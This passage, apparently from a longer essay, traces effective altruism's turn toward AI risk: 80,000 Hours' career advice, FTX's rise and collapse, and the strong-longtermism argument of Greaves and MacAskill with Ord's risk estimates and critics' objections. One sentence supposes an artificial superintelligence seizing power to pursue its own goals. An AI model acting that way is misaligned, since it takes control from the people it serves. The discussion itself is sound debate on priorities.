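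It is hard to say how many people changed careers as a result. By the early 2020s, over 3,000 people had told 80,000 Hours that it had led them to change their plans significantly, but not all of them were going into AI, and some would have changed course anyway. For several years 80,000 Hours weighted each change by how much good it expected the change to do. Someone who moved into AI safety could therefore count for far more than someone who moved into a cause the staff ranked lower, so a rising total was not evidence that the ranking was right. Where people ended up is better evidence. By 2019, AI had drawn far more of the most engaged members than global poverty had, although 80,000 Hours was only one of several influences on them.

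Readers who cared most about poverty or animals complained that the advice was less and less useful to them. 80,000 Hours replied that a person's talents and motivation also mattered, and it kept publishing some material and advertising jobs in other fields. Others set up services for the people 80,000 Hours no longer served well. Animal Advocacy Careers began in 2019, and in 2020 two effective altruists announced Probably Good, a careers service for people with a wider range of views about which causes matter most.

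In March 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, because it thought such systems could plausibly exist by 2030. It kept its older articles on other problems online. Some EA members regretted the decision, since many people had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for advice about something else.

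### From earning to give to FTX

In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was thinking of working for animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning to give, the advice for which 80,000 Hours first became known. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he left, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism and founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Tara Mac Aulay, who had contributed to Vaughan's launch post, helped him start it, and Tallinn was one of its early lenders. Mac Aulay and a number of colleagues left in 2018, partly because they thought Bankman-Fried took too many risks.

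In 2019 Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Investors valued it at $25 billion in October 2021, and that month *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $22.5 billion. Nearly all of this was his stake in FTX and a large holding of FTT, a token FTX had created. He could not have sold much of either without driving down its price.

*Forbes* also estimated that he had so far given away about $25 million, roughly 0.1% of his estimated fortune. He may have given somewhat more by the end of the year, but Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020 alone. His donations therefore explain very little of what happened between 2016 and 2021, though the prospect of much larger ones had more effect.

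### Planning for money that had not arrived

In July 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for nearly half of this, and Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX for about $16.5 billion. These donors had said they intended to give the money away, but most of it was still in shares or cryptocurrency. Effective altruists were spending only about $420 million a year, about 1% of the total.

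Todd estimated that committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of people had grown by only 10% to 20% a year. He concluded that the movement needed people who could run projects more than it needed donors. He therefore argued that fewer members should earn to give and more should try to start organisations that could one day use $100 million a year. His conclusion did not depend entirely on FTX, because without it the total would still have been almost $30 billion, enough for about 70 years of spending at the 2021 rate.

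Some funders were already acting as if time were scarcer than money. In the spring of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave an Oxford doctoral student $41,869, partly to pay for a cleaner and meal replacements to free up time for research. The fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, at least twice what it had spent in 2020, though it still had to raise some of the money.

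The expected fortune also changed Beckstead's plans. In late 2021 he left Open Philanthropy to run Bankman-Fried's foundation. Its Future Fund announced in February 2022 that it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

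## The philosophical argument for putting the far future first

The movement's philosophers published their fullest case for putting the far future first only after its largest funder and its career advisers had made AI risk a priority. Hilary Greaves, who ran the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and MacAskill circulated a draft paper in September 2019 and a revised version in June 2021. In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book for general readers that estimated the probability of the main existential risks. These works gave effective altruists who already prioritised AI risk a much more precise argument for their view, and gave critics specific premises and estimates to dispute.

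### Three premises

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) starts from the number of people who may live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with 10 billion people in each century, 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come. If it settles the Milky Way, the number could reach 10³⁶ or more. An average over these possibilities depends almost entirely on the largest ones, so even a 0.01% chance of settling the galaxy adds about 10³² people to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider cautious. For readers who distrust such speculation, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure leaves out space settlement and conscious computers. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable,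 a billion years from now.

They also assume that a person's well-being counts equally whenever that person lives. If well-being instead counted for 1% less with each passing year, the argument would fail, because with a steady population everything after the first century would carry only a little over a third of the total weight, even if humanity lasted for ever. Hardly any moral philosophers defend such a discount. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% favoured a discount rate of zero or close to it.

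The third premise is that people can do something now whose effects will last. Most actions have no predictable effect centuries later, so Greaves and MacAskill look for conditions that tend to persist once they begin. Extinction is the obvious example, and another is rule by an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. Such a system might seize power to pursue its own goals, or a dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then make it his successor. Software can copy itself and does not age, so its goals could shape civilisation for as long as civilisation lasts. Even slightly improving the chance of a good outcome would therefore matter for a very long time.

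Greaves and MacAskill conclude that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to choose. By the far future, they mean everything more than about 100 years from now.

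### From value to duty

This conclusion is about which options do the most good. Many people think morality often allows us to do less good than we could, for instance by favouring our own families, so Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to show that anyone has a duty to put the far future first. They argue that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. Most people in rich countries could meet these conditions by giving the same money to a different charity. Greaves and MacAskill compare the situation to wartime, when people accept sacrifices that would normally be too much to ask. They deny that their view would justify atrocities, because bans on serious wrongs may be close to absolute and there is nearly always a less brutal way to achieve the same benefit.

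The draft made bolder claims. In it, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that high stakes tend to outweigh moral rules and personal freedoms in general, and that by donating half their income, a middle-class person in a rich country could do as much good as saving millions of lives. They also wrote that we can often "simply ignore" an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years when we begin evaluating it, and then use those effects as little more than tie-breakers. Critics focused on this sentence. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill dropped it, limited their claim to the most important decisions, and added that they did not think near-term benefits were small in absolute terms. But they kept more of the idea than the new wording suggests, since they still recommend looking only at the far future when first narrowing down the options.

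The paper finally appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The chapter keeps the comparison with wartime.

### AI safety compared with malaria nets

Greaves and MacAskill test their view by comparing AI safety spending with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how much good AI safety work does, so they start from surveys. The median AI researcher in one survey and the median participant at a conference on catastrophic risks both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. Greaves and MacAskill lower this to 0.1% over the coming century to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent such a catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

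One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Multiplying this by the number of future lives gives the top row of the table. The next two rows use the paper's estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across.

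| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest population estimate, AI safety spending is about 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets, while pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective than nets and further asteroid work is about 800 times less. NASA's earlier asteroid survey was about twice as cost-effective as nets even on this estimate, but it has already found most of the large asteroids. A reader who won't count on space settlement or digital minds therefore has to rely mainly on AI, the cause whose numbers have the least evidence behind them. This makes doubts about AI risk unusually damaging to the wider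 theory, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same connection.

Greaves and MacAskill give a set of inputs that would reverse their result. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth as many as when spent on bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. Restoring any one of the three inputs to its earlier value makes AI safety spending the better option again.

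The 1% reduction is the shakiest number, because no survey supports it. It is a guess about tractability, which was also Karnofsky's biggest doubt. The 2019 version was based on an assumption that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001%, and with 10¹⁵ future people this made a $10,000 donation worth 100,000 lives. The 2021 version reaches the same 0.001% by multiplying two estimates. Readers can see the assumptions more easily, but they have little more evidence for the result. *Against Longtermism*, a 2020 critique of the draft, objects that advocates can always adjust numbers this loose until the far future wins. That is too strong, since some inputs do favour bed nets, but it is hard to say what observation would have led to those inputs being used in the paper.

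The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much the result depends on counting people who do not exist yet. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today and we ignored their descendants, the paper's cautious inputs would give 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of the figure for bed nets. Using the surveys' 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1% would raise this to 0.4, or 16 times the figure for nets. Someone who trusts the surveys and the 1% guess can therefore prefer spending on AI without accepting longtermism. Karnofsky's reasoning in 2016 was similar.

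### Ord's estimates

Ord thinks the danger is much greater than 0.1%. In *The Precipice* he counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and permanent rule by a terrible regime. He puts the chance of one in the next hundred years at one in six. AI that does not share human values accounts for more than half of this risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30. He gives nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets about one in a million.

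For natural risks, Ord can draw on the geological record and on humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, but for AI he has to use judgement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained his one in ten estimate as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

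Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat at length. Ord also noted that the total depends heavily on the few largest risks, which are among the least understood. *Critical Review of The Precipice* takes up that point and challenges his figures for AI and engineered pandemics. If both figures were ten times too high, the total risk would fall from about one in six to about one in 20, and the risk from AI would no longer be far larger than every other risk.

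In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed how four of the risks had changed. He thought that climate risk had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He found the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also led to faster vaccine development. In AI, language models had replaced the game-playing agents he originally had in mind, and many more people had become aware of the danger.

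### Can anyone steer the far future?

One objection is that we have no idea what our actions will do over thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval Christians who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread their faith by force, and would not have thought to promote science. We may be just as ignorant. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, that an estimate can allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. If no current project looks good enough, donors could also fund research into better ones or save their money until one appears.

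The reply works better for AI safety in general than for particular grants. People still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI raised or lowered the risk. If funders cannot tell whether such a large grant helped or hurt, multiplying its effect by 10²⁴ lives produces an enormous number that could be positive or negative.

Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about tiny probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people think it is permissible to save the 1,000, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. Their answer draws on work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay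 off than the one before but with a far bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the final gamble must at some point refuse a far bigger prize because it is slightly less likely, which also seems wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances may not be so small. In their example, spending $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller dangers. But on the same assumptions, a $10,000 donation lowers it by only one in ten billion, and they concede that the case is less clear for individuals. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to give to the Long-Term Future Fund than for a foundation with billions to spend.

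### Do we owe it to future people?

The calculation for extinction treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject this because they want to make existing people happy but see no comparable reason to create more happy people, so they regard extinction as terrible mainly for those who die. Greaves and MacAskill respond that AI differs from asteroids and pandemics because a superintelligence might well rule over a huge population for millions of years, and on nearly any view it matters whether those lives go well. This gives AI a second special role in the argument, but the response is weaker if AI wipes humans out, because the future population would then consist of machines, whose welfare would matter only if they were conscious.

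Andreas Mogensen, also at the Global Priorities Institute, disputes that the far future's value gives us an equally strong duty to protect it. His argument, which Southan (2022) sets out in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, relies on the non-identity problem. Any major decision about AI changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. If we neglect AI safety, people in a bad future cannot complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have been born otherwise. Our duty to prevent that future may then be much weaker than its badness suggests. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that governments clearly ought to act on climate change anyway.

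Greaves and MacAskill's answer shows that we have some duty to future people, but not that it outweighs our duty to people dying now. They compare helping the far future with voting, fighting in a just war and cutting carbon emissions, where each person helped gains very little. In a footnote they accept that none of these involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which may be a relevant difference. Wygnanski, a Catholic priest, argues in *Longtermism* that people made sacrifices in wartime because they felt the danger around them, and that a sound argument about the distant future will not move most people in the same way. This practical difficulty might help explain why so many donors kept giving to global health after the argument was published, though it does not make the argument wrong.

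### Is the future really so large?

David Thorstad, who co-edited the 2025 collection, questions whether a high risk of catastrophe is compatible with a vast expected future. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that Thorstad denies that a billion habitable years on Earth give us reason to expect an enormous number of people. Suppose Ord is right that the risk this century is one in six, and the risk stays the same in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it will then last about five more on average, which at 10 billion people a century means some 50 billion people. That is 2,000 times fewer than Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. With their other inputs unchanged, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.05 lives, only twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets. Ord's own figure for AI risk would multiply this by 100, so AI safety could still save far more lives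 than nets, but mostly because the danger is high.

The natural reply is that the risk might fall. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could reach safety afterwards. Even a 1% chance that it does, and that 10¹⁴ people then live, brings the expected number of future people back up to a trillion. Wilkinson finds the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive. But the large numbers then depend on a further guess about how safe the world will be after the arrival of a technology that does not yet exist.

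In a summary they wrote for Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question a different assumption, that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. Longtermists usually give extinction priority over smaller disasters for this reason. If a disaster killed 10% of people and the population never caught up, there would also be about 10% fewer future lives. Preventing it would then protect as many future lives per present life saved as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden find that recovery is not guaranteed in standard population models.

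Thorstad also argues that long-term effects do not outweigh short-term ones in most decisions. Greaves and MacAskill can largely accept this, since by 2021 they were defending their view only for the most important decisions. They also noted that AI safety and policy received very little money, with Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on the field, spending under $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney later acknowledged in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. A reader could accept the 2021 paper's argument and give the next $100 to AI safety, but still not know how effective altruists should divide hundreds of millions of dollars between AI and malaria nets.
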